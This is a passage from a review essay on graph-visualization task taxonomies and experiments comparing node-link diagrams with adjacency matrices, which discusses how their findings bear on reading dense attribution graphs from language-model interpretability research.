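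Seven unstructured interviews cannot show how common each task is, and Murray and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive. An earlier paper, *Extended LineSets* (Paduano and Forbes, 2015), gives the list some support. It also drew on interviews with seven experts, and its first task is to examine the upstream and downstream connections between two entities. However, Forbes worked on both papers and they describe this task very similarly, so the papers are probably not independent. Other visualization researchers have accepted that a specialised field may need its own task list. *2D, 2.5D, or 3D?* (2023), a study of networks in virtual reality, cites the pathway tasks as an example and uses a specialised taxonomy for its own multilayer networks.

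### Graphs without labels

Murray and colleagues added knowledge of a particular field. In *Visualization Tasks for Unlabeled Graphs*, Oddo, Smith and colleagues (2025) instead asked what people can do with a graph whose nodes have no meaningful names. They wanted a basis for testing plots that show only a graph's structure and look the same however its nodes are named or ordered. The 2006 taxonomy was of limited use for this because most of its topology tasks start from given nodes and its main list has no tasks that compare whole graphs.

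Oddo and colleagues reviewed 65 papers and rejected every task in 24 of them, including all of Saket and colleagues' group tasks. They describe each remaining task by a target, an action and a scope. In "Where in the graph are the bridge edges?", the target is a bridge, the action is to locate, and the scope is a single node or link. Other scopes are a part of a graph, a whole graph, a pair of graphs, and three or more graphs.

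They sorted graph data into four nested layers to decide which tasks to reject. An Unlabeled graph has only its structure. A Labeled graph adds lasting, meaningful names for its nodes, an Attributed graph adds data such as weights and signs, and an Augmented graph adds richer structure such as groups or time steps. Even with only four nodes, adding names increases the number of distinct connected graphs from 6 to 38.

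An attribution graph needs at least the Attributed layer, since its links have weights and signs. After researchers group its features, it belongs in the Augmented layer. Oddo and colleagues would also say that it needs labels to be directed. This is stricter than ordinary usage. Even without labels, a reader can tell a chain of three nodes from a graph in which two nodes both feed a third.

It is harder to say whether features count as labeled. Each has a layer and an index number from the start, so a program can tell it apart from the others, but the number means nothing to a reader. Input tokens and candidate outputs do have meaningful names, so a reader can trace an output back to the tokens that reach it before anyone has named a feature. The numbers are also enough to establish that every path from *a* to *y* goes through *s*. But to claim that the model computed a particular fact as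 an intermediate step, someone has to find out what *s* responds to.

Oddo and colleagues use their scheme to describe tasks from other fields. They translate the biologists' search for feedback loops as checking whether a graph contains cycles. This loses important information, because feedback requires a cycle whose links all run in the same direction around it, and they say an unlabeled graph has no directions. In the small graph, *b*, *p*, *s* and *q* form a cycle if we ignore direction, but nothing feeds back to *b*.

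They also estimated how well six kinds of picture would support 17 tasks. They call these estimates educated guesses, and they assume sparse graphs with at most three times as many links as nodes. A pruned attribution graph can have dozens of times as many links as nodes, so the estimates are a poor guide to how readable such a graph will be.

### Names that change meaning

Because these schemes borrow from one another, the same word often turns up with different definitions.

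| Name | One meaning | Another meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Common connection | Nodes linked to all the given nodes (Lee and colleagues) | Nodes connected to each other (*GuidelineExplorer*) |
| Follow a path | Follow a path already given (Lee and colleagues) | Follow a path or search for one (*GuidelineExplorer*) |
| Cluster | Nodes with many links among themselves (Lee and colleagues) | Any group, including one based on outside knowledge (Saket and colleagues) |
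| Identify | Read off information about a target already found (Brehmer and Munzner) | Find a target, trace a link or read a value (Wallinger and Kobourov) |

The changes in *GuidelineExplorer* look accidental, since it presents its list as the tasks of Lee and colleagues, but they could still mislead users. The program sorts design guidelines by task so that designers can check whether researchers tested a guideline on a particular task. A designer who wants to help readers find the shared inputs of two features would look under "common connection" and find a different task there.

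The meaning of a word can also depend on the type of display. In one of Saket and colleagues' group tasks, the display looks like a map of countries, so two groups count as neighbours if they share a border. They could share a border without any links between them. Wallinger and Kobourov make the same point about "tracing", which means following a link between two nodes in a node-link diagram, but following a route through space on a map of flights.

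### Sorting by topology or by purpose

An advantage of sorting tasks by topology is that many of them have a correct answer. A program can compute the shortest path between two nodes, so an experimenter can count people's errors and compare displays. But Lee and colleagues note that some tasks in their 2006 taxonomy, such as finding anomalies, clusters and correlations, have no correct answer that is easy to compare with a user's.

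Purposes are harder to test. Brehmer and Munzner say that their typology isn't detailed enough for experiments on how well people perform with particular displays. A question's wording also doesn't fully reveal its purpose. Saket and colleagues described the task "are these two groups neighbours?" in terms of why, how and what, but left open whether it begins with a lookup or a locate, because that depends on whether participants already know where the groups are.

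The argument for sorting by purpose is that the same path search can serve different purposes, which may call for different answers. A researcher presenting the path *b* → *q* → *y* can show its three nodes and hide everything else. That display would be bad for checking whether *b* needs *q* to reach *y*, because it would hide *b* → *p* → *s* → *y*, which remains if *q* is removed.

Finding one path and finding whether all paths share a node are both topology tasks, but the choice between them depends on the purpose. A researcher could learn little about their problem from a well-designed experiment on the wrong task.

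*Task Cube* (Rind, Aigner and colleagues, 2016) offers a way to keep both kinds of description. It surveys 37 ways of categorizing tasks and separates objectives, the questions a user wants to answer from data, from actions, the steps towards answering them. Neither list can replace the other, because the same objective may take one action in a specialised tool and many in a general one. In the attribution graph viewer, finding a node's strongest input takes one click, while tracing that input back to the prompt takes a click for every step.

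"Did the model use this fact?" is an objective in this sense. Before testing how well people can answer it from a graph, a researcher has to decide whether one path through the right feature counts as use, or whether the model's answer has to depend on that feature.

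## Experiments that compare performance across tasks

In a typical graph-reading experiment, some participants see a graph as a node-link diagram and others see it as an adjacency matrix, and the experimenters compare their speed and accuracy on several tasks. The aim is usually to find out which drawing is better. The results are also evidence about whether the categories in the 2006 taxonomy describe different kinds of work or only shorter and longer versions of the same work.

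### Questions based on the 2006 categories

In *Understanding node-link and matrix visualizations of networks*, Ren, Marusich and colleagues (2019) wrote their questions to fit the 2006 categories. They recruited 600 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and split them into six groups of 100, each of which saw one of two social networks in one of three forms. The smaller network had 20 people and 19 links, and the larger had 50 people and 71 links. Both came from simulated intelligence material, one from a US Army exercise set around Kandahar and the other from invented reports about a terrorist group in England. The links had no direction or weight.

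One form was a node-link diagram. The other two were matrices that differed only in the order of their rows and columns. One matrix grouped people by their made-up town, and the other put the best-connected people first.

Participants answered 17 questions in random order. Ren and colleagues discarded one because its wording differed between the networks, which left 16. In the examples below, letters replace the names.

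| Category | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adjacency | 3 | "Which person has the most direct connections?" |
| Accessibility | 4 | "How many people are exactly two hops away from A?" |
| Common connection | 2 | "How many people are directly connected to both A and B?" |
| Connectivity | 3 | "What is the minimum number of hops between A and B?" |
| Attribute | 4 | "How many people are in Town T?" |

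One of the connectivity questions is whether two people would still be connected if a third left the network. This is close to asking whether every path between two nodes passes through a third, but the results for the connectivity category combine it with two questions about shortest paths.

When a participant pointed at a name in the question, the display highlighted that person, so there was no need to search for the label. Pointing at a person in the graph turned that person's neighbours orange. To name everyone directly connected to A, a participant therefore had to do little more than point at A and copy the orange names, whichever drawing they had. Participants could also draw on the display with a pen tool. There was no time limit, and anyone who was stuck could skip a question.

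### Results by category

People with the node-link diagram were faster and more accurate overall. They took 23 percent less time than people with one matrix and 19 percent less than people with the other. Ren and colleagues match these figures to the matrices one way in their results and the opposite way in their conclusion, but the difference between the matrices was not significant. Everyone was slower and less accurate on the larger network, where the diagram's advantage was also smaller.

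The diagram's lead over the matrix depended on the question category. Questions about common connections and connectivity took the longest, and accuracy was lowest on those two categories and accessibility. On these three, accuracy was much lower than on the easier categories for matrix users, but only slightly lower for diagram users. The two drawings were much closer on adjacency and attribute questions. People with the town-ordered matrix were slightly faster than diagram users on attribute questions, though this could easily be chance (p = 0.36). Overall, both time and accuracy varied significantly between categories (p < 0.001 for each).

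Ren and colleagues also grouped the questions by how many hops a participant had to search. Counting the people in a town needs none, finding neighbours needs one, and the accessibility questions need up to three. The diagram's advantage tended to grow with the number of hops.

Matrix users were much slower at first but sped up more quickly with practice, and by the last questions all three groups took about the same time. The figures of 19 and 23 percent are averages over the whole session, so a longer session would probably have made them smaller. Accuracy did not improve with practice, so matrix users' lower accuracy is better evidence than their slower times that the matrix was harder to use.

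The experiment may understate the diagram's advantage. In the diagram group, 94 percent of the people who began training finished the experiment, compared with 78 and 79 percent in the matrix groups. If people who struggled were more likely to quit, the matrix users who finished were better than average.

Ren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Berardi, Solovey and Cummings in which US Air Force intelligence analysts also did better with a node-link diagram when looking for leaders and clusters in a network of 34 people. This result is useful because most people recruited online may have little experience with network drawings. Asking people how experienced they are is not much help, because participants in the 600-person experiment who called themselves very familiar with these drawings were less accurate than those who said they were not familiar.

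### More steps or different steps?

None of this shows that the categories make different demands. A harder task may simply have more steps.

Suppose reading a question takes 10 seconds, and each search step takes 5 seconds with a diagram and 7 with a matrix. A two-step task then takes 20 seconds with the diagram and 24 with the matrix, and a six-step task takes 40 and 52 seconds. The difference grows from 4 seconds to 12, or from 17 percent of the matrix time to 23 percent, even though the time per step hasn't changed. Errors can build up in the same way. If people get each step right 98 percent of the time with a diagram and 95 percent with a matrix, their accuracy is 96 and 90 percent on the two-step task, and 89 and 74 percent on the six-step task.

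Ren and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Their main results fit Lee and colleagues' claim that complex graph tasks are series of simple ones, and would look much the same if all the topology questions used one kind of step. Common connection is a partial exception. Its questions need a search of only one hop, like those about adjacency, yet the diagram's lead was much larger for common connection. But these questions also have more steps, because a reader has to search from two people and compare the results.

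A reversal, in which one drawing is better for one task and worse for another, is stronger evidence. Statisticians call this a crossover interaction. If a matrix slows down every step, it will slow down every task, so the number of steps alone cannot produce a reversal. Unfamiliarity with matrices or a weaker group of participants cannot produce one either, since these would make matrix users perform worse on every task.

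The difference between the drawings on each task has to be large enough to rule out chance, so a difference on one task and a tie on the other is not a reversal. Speed can also mislead, because people who give up early finish quickly. A convincing reversal shows only that the two tasks differ in some demand that the drawings support unequally, not what that demand is or what perceptual process is behind it. Tasks that show no reversal may still differ in ways that neither drawing helps with.

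Ren and colleagues did find reversals, but the order of the matrix rows explains them. On the 50-person network, participants whose matrix listed the best-connected people first were faster and more accurate than diagram users at finding the person with the most connections. Participants using the same matrix did badly on the path questions. This reversal meets the test, but the sorting had already put the answer at the top of the matrix. The difference in finding the best-connected person was not significant on the 20-person network, where that person is easier to spot in a diagram.

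The two matrices had the same cells in a different order. People with the town-ordered matrix took 19 percent longer on adjacency questions than people with the other matrix, but 19 percent less time on attribute questions. A designer can therefore choose an order to suit the question, but the result doesn't indicate whether finding a path is a different kind of work from finding a common neighbour.

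### Common neighbours and paths

Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2019) provide better evidence on that point in *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices*. They tested 864 people online with 14 tasks and two larger networks. One had 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 links between ingredients that recipes often combine. The other had 332 US airports, with 2,126 links between airports connected by frequent flights. Participants could zoom, pan and highlight nodes, and most tasks had a time limit of 10 to 60 seconds.

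Node-link users did better at comparing how many links two nodes had, checking whether two nodes were linked, judging distances, finding the length of a shortest path and counting the nodes within two links. Matrix users did better at finding common neighbours and at most of the tasks about groups of nodes.

Okoe and colleagues divided the tasks into five sets and gave each participant one set and one drawing. Three of the sets contain a reversal.

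| Set | Better with a node-link diagram | Better with a matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pick which of two nodes has more links | Judge which of two clusters has more links inside it |
| 2 | Estimate which of two pairs of nodes is closer | Select all the common neighbours of two nodes |
| 5 | Count the nodes within two links of a node | Pick which of three named nodes is linked to both of two others |

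In each row, the same people produced both results. If the matrix users in the second set had simply been more able or more careful, they should have been better at judging distances too.

The scoring leaves some room for doubt. When participants had to select all the common neighbours, their score was the share of the true answers they selected, with no penalty for wrong ones, so someone who clicked on too many nodes could still get full marks. But the task in the fifth set was a choice between three named nodes, which Okoe and colleagues marked as right or wrong, and participants also did better with the matrix there. The agreement between these results also matters because the researchers ran dozens of comparisons, so a single result favouring one drawing could be luck.

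The shortest-path results show why a reversal in speed should be interpreted carefully. On the ingredient network, node-link users were more accurate but matrix users were faster. *Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (2017), which covers that network alone, explains that many matrix users had given up early. The times alone would have suggested that matrices are good for finding paths.

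The airport experiment, run about two years after the first, serves as a repeat of it. According to Okoe and colleagues, the significant results conflicted only on the time for shortest paths, where node-link users were now faster. The same team ran both experiments with the same software, so any bias in how they had built the matrix would have affected both. For example, to select a node's neighbours, participants had to find marks in the matrix and trace them back to the labels, which might have been easier if the labels had stayed in view. In one pair of cases, average accuracy was 79 percent when the node's row was near the top of the matrix and 50 percent when it was near the bottom, far from the labels.

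The results also differed between two tasks that the 2006 taxonomy classifies under connectivity. The matrix was better for comparing how tightly linked two clusters were, while the node-link diagram was better for finding shortest paths. This supports the earlier suspicion that connectivity is too broad a category for predicting performance.

The two experiments disagree on the common connection task. Ren and colleagues found that participants did far better with the diagram, while Okoe and colleagues found that they did better with the matrix. Both experiments used the 2006 definition, so wording does not explain the disagreement. One possible cause is that the networks differed. People in Ren and colleagues' network had two or three neighbours on average, and two sets of that size are easy to compare in a diagram. Airports in Okoe and colleagues' network had about thirteen on average,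 and the best-connected airports presumably had many more.

The highlighting tools also differed. In the matrix of the 864-person experiment, a participant could colour the rows of both nodes at once and then look for columns marked in both. In the 600-person experiment, pointing at someone highlighted only that person's neighbours, so a participant had to remember the first set or mark it with the pen before looking at the second. Neither team varied size and highlighting separately, so it isn't clear which matters more.

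The attribution graph viewer is more like the second arrangement, because its side panel lists the inputs of one node at a time. To find which inputs two features share, a researcher has to keep track of one list while looking at the other. The comparison would probably be easier if the viewer showed the two rows together with their columns lined up.

### Dense graphs

The experiment that started this line of work used denser graphs. In *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations*, Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola (2004) tested seven tasks on random graphs of 20, 50 and 100 nodes, with densities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The tasks included estimating the number of nodes, finding a particular link and finding a path.

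Ghoniem and colleagues report that matrices did better than node-link diagrams on most tasks once a graph had more than 20 nodes, and that only path finding consistently favoured node-link diagrams. Paths were therefore easier to find in a diagram even on graphs where matrices were better for most other tasks. Later papers describe this result differently. Ren and colleagues make an exception for path finding, which matches the original paper. Okoe and colleagues write that matrices were better for all tasks on large, dense graphs, which would mean that node-link diagrams had no advantage on those graphs.

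The densities are easy to misread. In a survey called *Exploring the limits of complexity*, Yoghourdjian, Archambault and colleagues (2018) note that Ghoniem and colleagues proposed a measure based on a square root:

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{L}{N^2}}$$

where $L$ is the number of links and $N$ the number of nodes. On this measure, a graph of 100 nodes has 400 links at a density of 0.2 and 3,600 at a density of 0.6.

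Ren and colleagues use a more common measure of density, the share of all possible links that are present, and report 0.10 and 0.06 for their networks. On the square-root measure, these become 0.22 and 0.17, close to the 0.2 of the sparsest graphs in the 2004 experiment. The two experiments therefore conflict less than they seem to, since the 2004 experiment found matrices better for most tasks on graphs that were mostly dense, while Ren and colleagues found diagrams better on sparse graphs.

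Ren and colleagues instead point to the structure of their social networks, in which a few people had many links and most had few. This can make a diagram easier to read than one of a random graph. It may well be part of the explanation, but in their own results the diagram's lead shrank as the network grew. The two experiments being compared also differed in density, type of graph and order of rows, so comparing them cannot separate the causes.

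### Overview tasks at 500 nodes

Most of the evidence on larger networks comes from overview tasks, where a rough impression is enough. In *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022) tested 150 people online with directed networks, most of which had about 500 nodes. The pictures were static, so participants could not zoom or highlight.

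Besides node-link diagrams and matrices, they tested a bipartite layout, which draws every node twice, on a vertical line at the left and on another at the right. Each link runs from its start node on the left to its end node on the right. Average accuracy on the four tasks that used all three drawings was as follows.

| Task | Nodes | Node-link | Matrix | Bipartite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a network to one of four types | 500 | 54% | 92% | 86% |
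| Count the clusters | 500 | 81% | 77% | 66% |
| Pick which of two networks has more links | 500 | 88% | 90% | 76% |
| Decide whether a node has more incoming or outgoing links | 50 | 72% | 80% | 81% |

Guessing would give 25 percent on the first task and 50 percent on the last two, so the scores on incoming and outgoing links are less impressive than they look.

In the first task, the example pictures could show much sparser or denser networks than the one participants had to match. The matrix and the bipartite layout keep a recognizable pattern when links are added, but a node-link diagram of a dense network tends to become a tangle whatever the network's type.

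The bipartite layout led the node-link diagram by about 33 points at matching types but trailed it by 15 points at counting clusters, and both differences were significant. Both drawings show links as lines, so a general advantage of lines over cells cannot explain this reversal. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that a node-link diagram shows a cluster in two ways, through its links and through the closeness of its nodes on the page. In a sparse network, the closeness remains visible even though there are few links.

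The node-link diagram and the matrix do not meet the test. Participants were far better at matching types with the matrix, but the diagram's 4-point lead at counting clusters was not significant (p = 0.23). Abdelaal and colleagues recommend the diagram over both alternatives for finding clusters, which goes further than this comparison supports. In the 864-person experiment, people were better at counting clusters with a matrix, but the clusters were coloured, so participants could count colours without deciding where one cluster ended and another began.

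In these experiments, only the task about incoming and outgoing links depends on direction. Participants using the diagram did worst on dense networks, where they had to find the arrowhead of every line that met the node. Attribution graphs avoid some of this difficulty because their layout shows direction, although the lines can still overlap.

Abdelaal and colleagues had planned to use 500 nodes for this task as well, but cut the number to 50 after finding that the task was not realistic with 500 nodes without interaction. To keep the experiment short, they left out three other tasks they had considered: looking up a node, finding the common neighbours of two nodes and finding a path between two nodes. The experiment therefore does not show whether the reversal between common neighbours and paths continues at 500 nodes.

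### The sizes of graph that studies use

Most experiments use much smaller graphs than these. Yoghourdjian and colleagues surveyed 152 experiments on node-link diagrams published up to March 2018. The median graph size was about 50 nodes and 73 links, and 80 percent of the experiments used graphs of 100 nodes or fewer. The most common sizes were 50, 20 and 100 nodes, in that order. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that experimenters choose such round numbers arbitrarily. Only 87 of the experiments reported the number of links, even though more links usually mean more crossings and make the diagram harder to read.

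The focus on small graphs matters more because experiments on large graphs tended to use different tasks. Across the whole survey, 47 percent of tasks were topology tasks and 21 percent were overview tasks. For graphs with 1,000 nodes or more, the shares were 30 percent and 43 percent. Many experiments with large graphs also showed only part of the graph at once and didn't report how many nodes were on the screen, so a graph of 5,000 nodes may have been no harder to read than one of 50.

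People often struggled with detailed tasks on larger graphs. The survey describes an experiment by Moscovich and others in which people looked for a node's neighbours among 1,000 nodes. They made more errors and took longer with 2,488 links than with 1,485. Another experiment, with 900 nodes and 2,500 links, had an error rate above 50 percent.

Dense graphs have been studied even less than large ones. In 78 percent of the experiments, the graphs had fewer than a tenth of the possible links. Yoghourdjian and colleagues found that every experiment using graphs with at least ten nodes and more than a fifth of the possible links tested an alternative to the ordinary node-link diagram, either matrix-like drawings or ways of merging links.

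The earlier example of a pruned attribution graph has 300 nodes and 20,000 links, about 22 percent of the possible links by the survey's measure. The table below compares it with the graphs in this section. Where an experiment used a range of densities, the table gives the densest of its largest graphs.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Links per node | Square-root density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, smaller | 20 | 19 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
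| Ren and colleagues, larger | 50 | 71 | 1.4 | 0.17 |
| Ghoniem and colleagues | 100 | 3,600 | 36 | 0.60 |
| Okoe and colleagues, ingredients | 258 | 1,090 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| Okoe and colleagues, airports | 332 | 2,126 | 6.4 | 0.14 |
| Abdelaal and colleagues | 500 | 16,000 | 32 | 0.25 |
| Example attribution graph | 300 | 20,000 | 67 | 0.47 |

The example has nearly twice as many links per node as any graph in these experiments. The 2004 experiment tested the graphs closest to it in density, and people did better with matrices on most tasks and with node-link diagrams on path tasks. The same pattern is a reasonable first guess for attribution graphs, but the graphs in that experiment had at most 100 nodes, and it is hard to follow one line among 20,000 without software help.

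Attribution graphs also have weighted links, but the path questions in the experiments of Ren and Okoe treated every link as equal, so the shortest path was the one with the fewest links. A reader of an attribution graph usually wants the paths that contributed most, which may be longer. Okoe and colleagues mention one result on weighted graphs, by Alper and others, who found that matrices were better than node-link diagrams for comparing two weighted graphs of brain connections. This result is relevant to comparing the attribution graphs of two prompts, but not to following a strong path through one of them.

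## Which perceptual processes each task uses

A reversal between two drawings shows that two tasks make different demands on the reader, but it doesn't identify those demands. To identify them, Bae, Cave and colleagues (2025) draw on research into how people see. In *Bridging Network Science and Vision Science*, they connect common network tasks to five general processes: attention, visual search, perceptual organization, ensemble coding and object recognition. If they can explain why a drawing suits one task, they should be able to predict which others it will suit.

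*Perception in Network Visualization* (Klein, Kobourov and colleagues, 2023) describes the seminar in Germany where the project began. Four of the six authors listed 27 phenomena from vision science that might matter for reading networks. They sorted these into six classes, which the team later reduced to five.

| Process | What it does | Example in a node-link diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Limits detailed processing to part of what is in view | Looking at one node and its neighbours and ignoring the rest |
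| Visual search | Moves attention from item to item until it finds a target | Looking for a named node among many |
| Perceptual organization | Groups separate marks into larger units | Seeing nodes that are close together as a group |
| Ensemble coding | Estimates a property of a whole set at a glance | Judging which part of the diagram has the most links |
| Object recognition | Matches a shape to one in long-term memory | Recognizing three linked nodes as a triangle |

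How long a visual search takes depends on what surrounds the target. A single red node among grey ones stands out however many grey ones there are. If all the nodes look alike, the reader has to check them one by one, so the search takes longer as the graph grows. Most diagrams and matrices require this one-by-one checking, though Bae and colleagues make an exception for layouts that arrange nodes in layers. Attribution graphs have such a layout, so a reader who knows a feature's layer and token knows roughly where to look, but may still have to pick it out from dozens of others in the same place.

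Ensemble coding works only on sets, so someone may see at once that the links are denser on the left of a diagram without being able to tell which two nodes any one link joins. Nodes in a dense area can also look connected when the lines merely pass between them.

### Four tasks, step by step

To count a node's neighbours in a node-link diagram, a reader searches for the node and then focuses on the lines that meet it. If there are fewer than four, the reader sees the number immediately, which psychologists call subitizing. For larger numbers, ensemble coding gives a quick but less precise estimate, and getting the exact number requires counting the lines one at a time.

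In the small example graph, a reader can take in *b*'s two outputs or *y*'s three inputs at a glance. Nobody can do that with 67 inputs, the average per node in the earlier example of a pruned attribution graph. An experiment on nodes with two or three neighbours may therefore measure an ability that readers cannot use on larger graphs, even when the question is worded the same way.

Finding which nodes are reachable depends heavily on attention, because the reader has to stay on one line until it reaches the next node. Bae and colleagues cite psychology experiments in which people traced curves at about 40 degrees of visual angle per second. A desktop monitor is roughly that wide at a normal viewing distance, so tracing one clear line should take about a second at most. But those experiments did not use networks, where a reader can slip onto the wrong line at a crossing.

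The five processes explain tracing better than they explain keeping track of visited nodes, which takes memory. Memory is not one of the five, although the earlier list of six had a class called "internal representation". Bae and colleagues do address memory by proposing a program that follows the reader's gaze and keeps the relevant links highlighted so that the reader does not have to remember them.

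Their main table has no entry for finding the neighbours that two nodes share. Its "common connection" heading covers finding shortest paths, clusters, connected components and bridges, all of which the 2006 taxonomy classes as connectivity. This is a third meaning of "common connection", besides the two in the earlier table of names. Articulation points have a separate heading, "end points".

The definitions still suggest how people might find shared neighbours. In a diagram, a reader could split attention between the two nodes, which makes it harder to process either one, or remember one node's neighbours and check them against the other's. In a matrix with the two rows next to each other, every shared neighbour appears as a pair of filled cells, one above the other. Perceptual organization would group the two cells, so the reader would only have to scan for pairs. This may partly explain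 why Okoe and colleagues' participants did better with a matrix, where they could colour both rows at once, but it is only a guess because the rows were not necessarily adjacent.

Seeing clusters requires no tracing, unlike finding a shortest path. Readers use ensemble coding to pick out areas with many links and perceptual organization to group nodes that are close together or share a colour, and experienced readers may recognize a familiar shape. These processes reveal clusters only if the layout puts linked nodes near each other. In an attribution graph, marks may be crowded together just because many features are active on one token, but readers are likely to see them as a group anyway.

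### Explaining earlier experiments

Bae and colleagues use the five processes to explain four earlier results. In an experiment by Yoghourdjian and others, people counted the separate components of a network faster and more accurately with a node-link diagram than with a matrix. Bae and colleagues propose that perceptual organization explains this, because white space separates the components in the diagram but not in the matrix.

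Holten and others asked people whether two nodes were connected, and people did better with tapered or animated links than with curved ones. Bae and colleagues suggest that tapered and animated links may hold attention better, and propose testing this by counting how often people's gaze shifts.

Al-Naami and others asked people to count clusters. When the clusters were loose or hard to separate, people did better with layouts that place the nodes in order along a curve than with force-directed layouts, which treat links as springs that pull nodes together. Ensemble coding explains this, since the ordered layouts concentrate the links into distinct dense patches.

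The remaining result, from *A Comparison of User-Generated and Automatic Graph Layouts* (Dwyer, Lee and colleagues, 2009), seems to contradict the common graph-drawing rule of avoiding crossings. The researchers showed 194 people twelve layouts of a social network with 50 nodes and about 75 links. Nine were drawn by hand in an earlier study and three by a program. Each person chose two layouts and did four tasks with each, including finding a clique of six people who were all friends with one another.

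In the force-directed layout, 97 percent of people found the clique, and correct answers took 8 seconds on average. In the orthogonal layout, which uses right-angled bends, 80 percent found it, and correct answers took 27 seconds on average, even though this layout had only 7 crossings and the force-directed layout had 13.

Bae and colleagues attribute this to object recognition. A clique usually looks like a tight bundle of nodes with many crossings, so the crossings help people recognize it. Simple geometry supports this explanation. If six nodes form a ring and straight lines join every pair, the lines cross 15 times, once for each set of four nodes. A layout with only 7 crossings cannot show the clique in that form.

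The evidence for this comparison is weak, however. Only ten people used the orthogonal layout. Dwyer and colleagues say this is too few to be conclusive, and they left the layout out of their statistical tests. People also chose their own layouts, so those who chose the orthogonal one may have differed from the rest. Dwyer and colleagues suggest that the many right-angled bends in the links inside the clique are another possible cause. Bends could make each line harder to trace, which would be a problem of attention, not recognition. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by straightening the links without moving the nodes.

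A more convincing result about tasks comes from the circular layout in the same experiment, where the members of the clique lay almost in a line along one side of the circle, with their links squeezed together at narrow angles. Only one person (4 percent) found the clique in that layout, but 93 percent found the articulation point, about the same as with the force-directed layout. The participants' ability is unlikely to explain the low score on the clique task, since the same people did so well on the other one. The 2006 taxonomy classes both tasks as connectivity.

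Across the twelve layouts, Dwyer and colleagues found no strong relation between the number of crossings and speed or accuracy. But crossings inside a clique may help people see it, while crossings along a path may make the path harder to follow. If so, a single count for the whole drawing would hide both effects.

Bae and colleagues proposed all four of their explanations after the results were known, and they deliberately looked for experiments relevant to the processes in their framework. The framework synthesizes expert judgement and includes no new experiment. As a next step, they recommend making one process easier or harder to see whether performance changes.

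The framework also covers only static drawings of unweighted, undirected networks with 21 to 50 nodes and between one and two links per node. Attribution graphs fall outside all of these limits. Weights, for example, give the reader more to perceive. If a drawing shows weight as thickness, ensemble coding might give a reader the average thickness of a node's incoming links, but finding the thickest one would take a visual search. Clicking on the node to get a sorted list of those links avoids that search, so an interactive viewer can change which processes a task requires.

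### When people give up on shortest paths

One question that Klein and colleagues list from the seminar is when readers switch from exact methods to approximate ones, and when they stop trying. There was already some evidence for one task, finding shortest paths. Two years after the survey of graph sizes, its lead author and a different team tested how hard this task is as graphs grow, and measured how hard people's brains and bodies were working (Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues, 2020, *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*).

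The 22 participants all had a background in computer science, and each saw 42 node-link diagrams. The graphs had from 25 to 175 nodes, in steps of 25, with two, four or six links per node. The links had no weights, and the method for generating the graphs gave a few nodes many more links than the rest. In each diagram, two nodes were orange, and participants had to find how many nodes lay between them on the shortest path. They could answer "unsure" instead of guessing, but they could not highlight anything or trace lines with the mouse. After each answer, they rated the difficulty on a nine-point scale.

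During the task, participants wore a heart monitor and a cap with 32 electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain, while an eye tracker measured their pupils. The start and end nodes were orange, so participants did not have to search for them, and the results mostly concern the search for the path between them.

People failed at surprisingly small sizes. The table shows the smallest graphs for which more than half the answers were wrong or unsure.

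| Links per node | Nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 75 | 300 |
| 6 | 50 | 300 |

With six links per node and 75 or more nodes, accuracy was about 17 percent, no better than guessing. The limits differ by a factor of two when measured in nodes but are closer when measured in links, at 200 to 300. The example attribution graph has 20,000 links, more than sixty times as many.

Response times alone would not have shown much of this. At six links per node, people took no longer on large graphs than on small ones, probably because they quickly saw that they couldn't do the task and answered "unsure". When Yoghourdjian and colleagues excluded those answers, response times again increased with graph size.

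### Brain activity and effort

For the brain recordings, the team looked at theta activity, slow waves that usually strengthen as people hold more in memory. They analysed the last five seconds before each answer and compared the graphs each person had rated easy with those they had rated hard. Two recordings had technical faults, which left 20 people in the analysis.

On easy graphs, most of the activity was towards the back of the head, over areas that process vision and space. On hard graphs, activity also appeared over the left frontal area, which the team links to working memory. They interpret this to mean that people judge the routes by eye when the graph is easy, but work through them step by step when it is hard, remembering the best one so far.

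If this is right, the processes a task uses can change with the size of the graph. Finding a shortest path may be mainly visual on a 25-node graph but depend much more on memory on a 75-node graph. Bae and colleagues' framework assigns processes to tasks at one range of sizes, so it can't show this change.

The recordings are only moderate evidence for this interpretation. Scalp electrodes locate brain activity only roughly, and each brain area takes part in many kinds of thinking. The team also chose the electrodes where activity differed most between easy and hard graphs, then tested that difference on the same recordings, which makes a large difference more likely to appear. They advise caution because the signals were noisy and participants may have used different strategies.

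To see how effort changed with difficulty, the team combined accuracy, response time and rated difficulty into one score for each graph. As this score increased, pupil size and activity at seven of the nine chosen electrodes rose and then fell, although the team had expected these physical signs of effort to keep rising. People probably stopped trying on the hardest graphs. The fall appeared even though the analysis left out "unsure" answers, so some people had apparently given up without saying so.

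Dense graphs make the screen darker, which widens the pupils and may have affected the results. However, this effect cannot easily explain why pupils shrank when the task became very hard, because it would make them widest on the densest graphs. Heart measurements did not follow this pattern, perhaps because they also respond to stress.

### What made a path hard to find

Features of the whole graph predicted difficulty best. The number of nodes, the number of links and a measure of the angles at which links crossed each explained about 70 percent of the variation in difficulty between graphs. The number of link crossings on the shortest paths explained 47 percent. The length and straightness of those paths were poor predictors on their own, but length and the crossing-angle measure together explained 84 percent.

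In an earlier experiment, Ware and others had found nearly the opposite. The length and straightness of the shortest path mattered most, and the total number of crossings was a poor predictor. But their graphs had only 42 nodes and few crossings, and 93 percent of answers were correct. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suggest that people in that experiment found the right path quickly, so their time depended on that path's features. In the harder graphs, people had to consider many wrong paths first, so the rest of the graph mattered more.

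This fits the earlier distinction between finding a path and following one. A reader must deal with the clutter of the whole graph to find a path, but mainly with the lines on that path once it is known, for example because a researcher has highlighted it.

The analysis cannot show which feature causes the difficulty, because larger graphs also had more links and more crossings. The two orange nodes were also always on opposite sides of the drawing, which may have made the paths too similar for their differences to matter.

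### One task or several?

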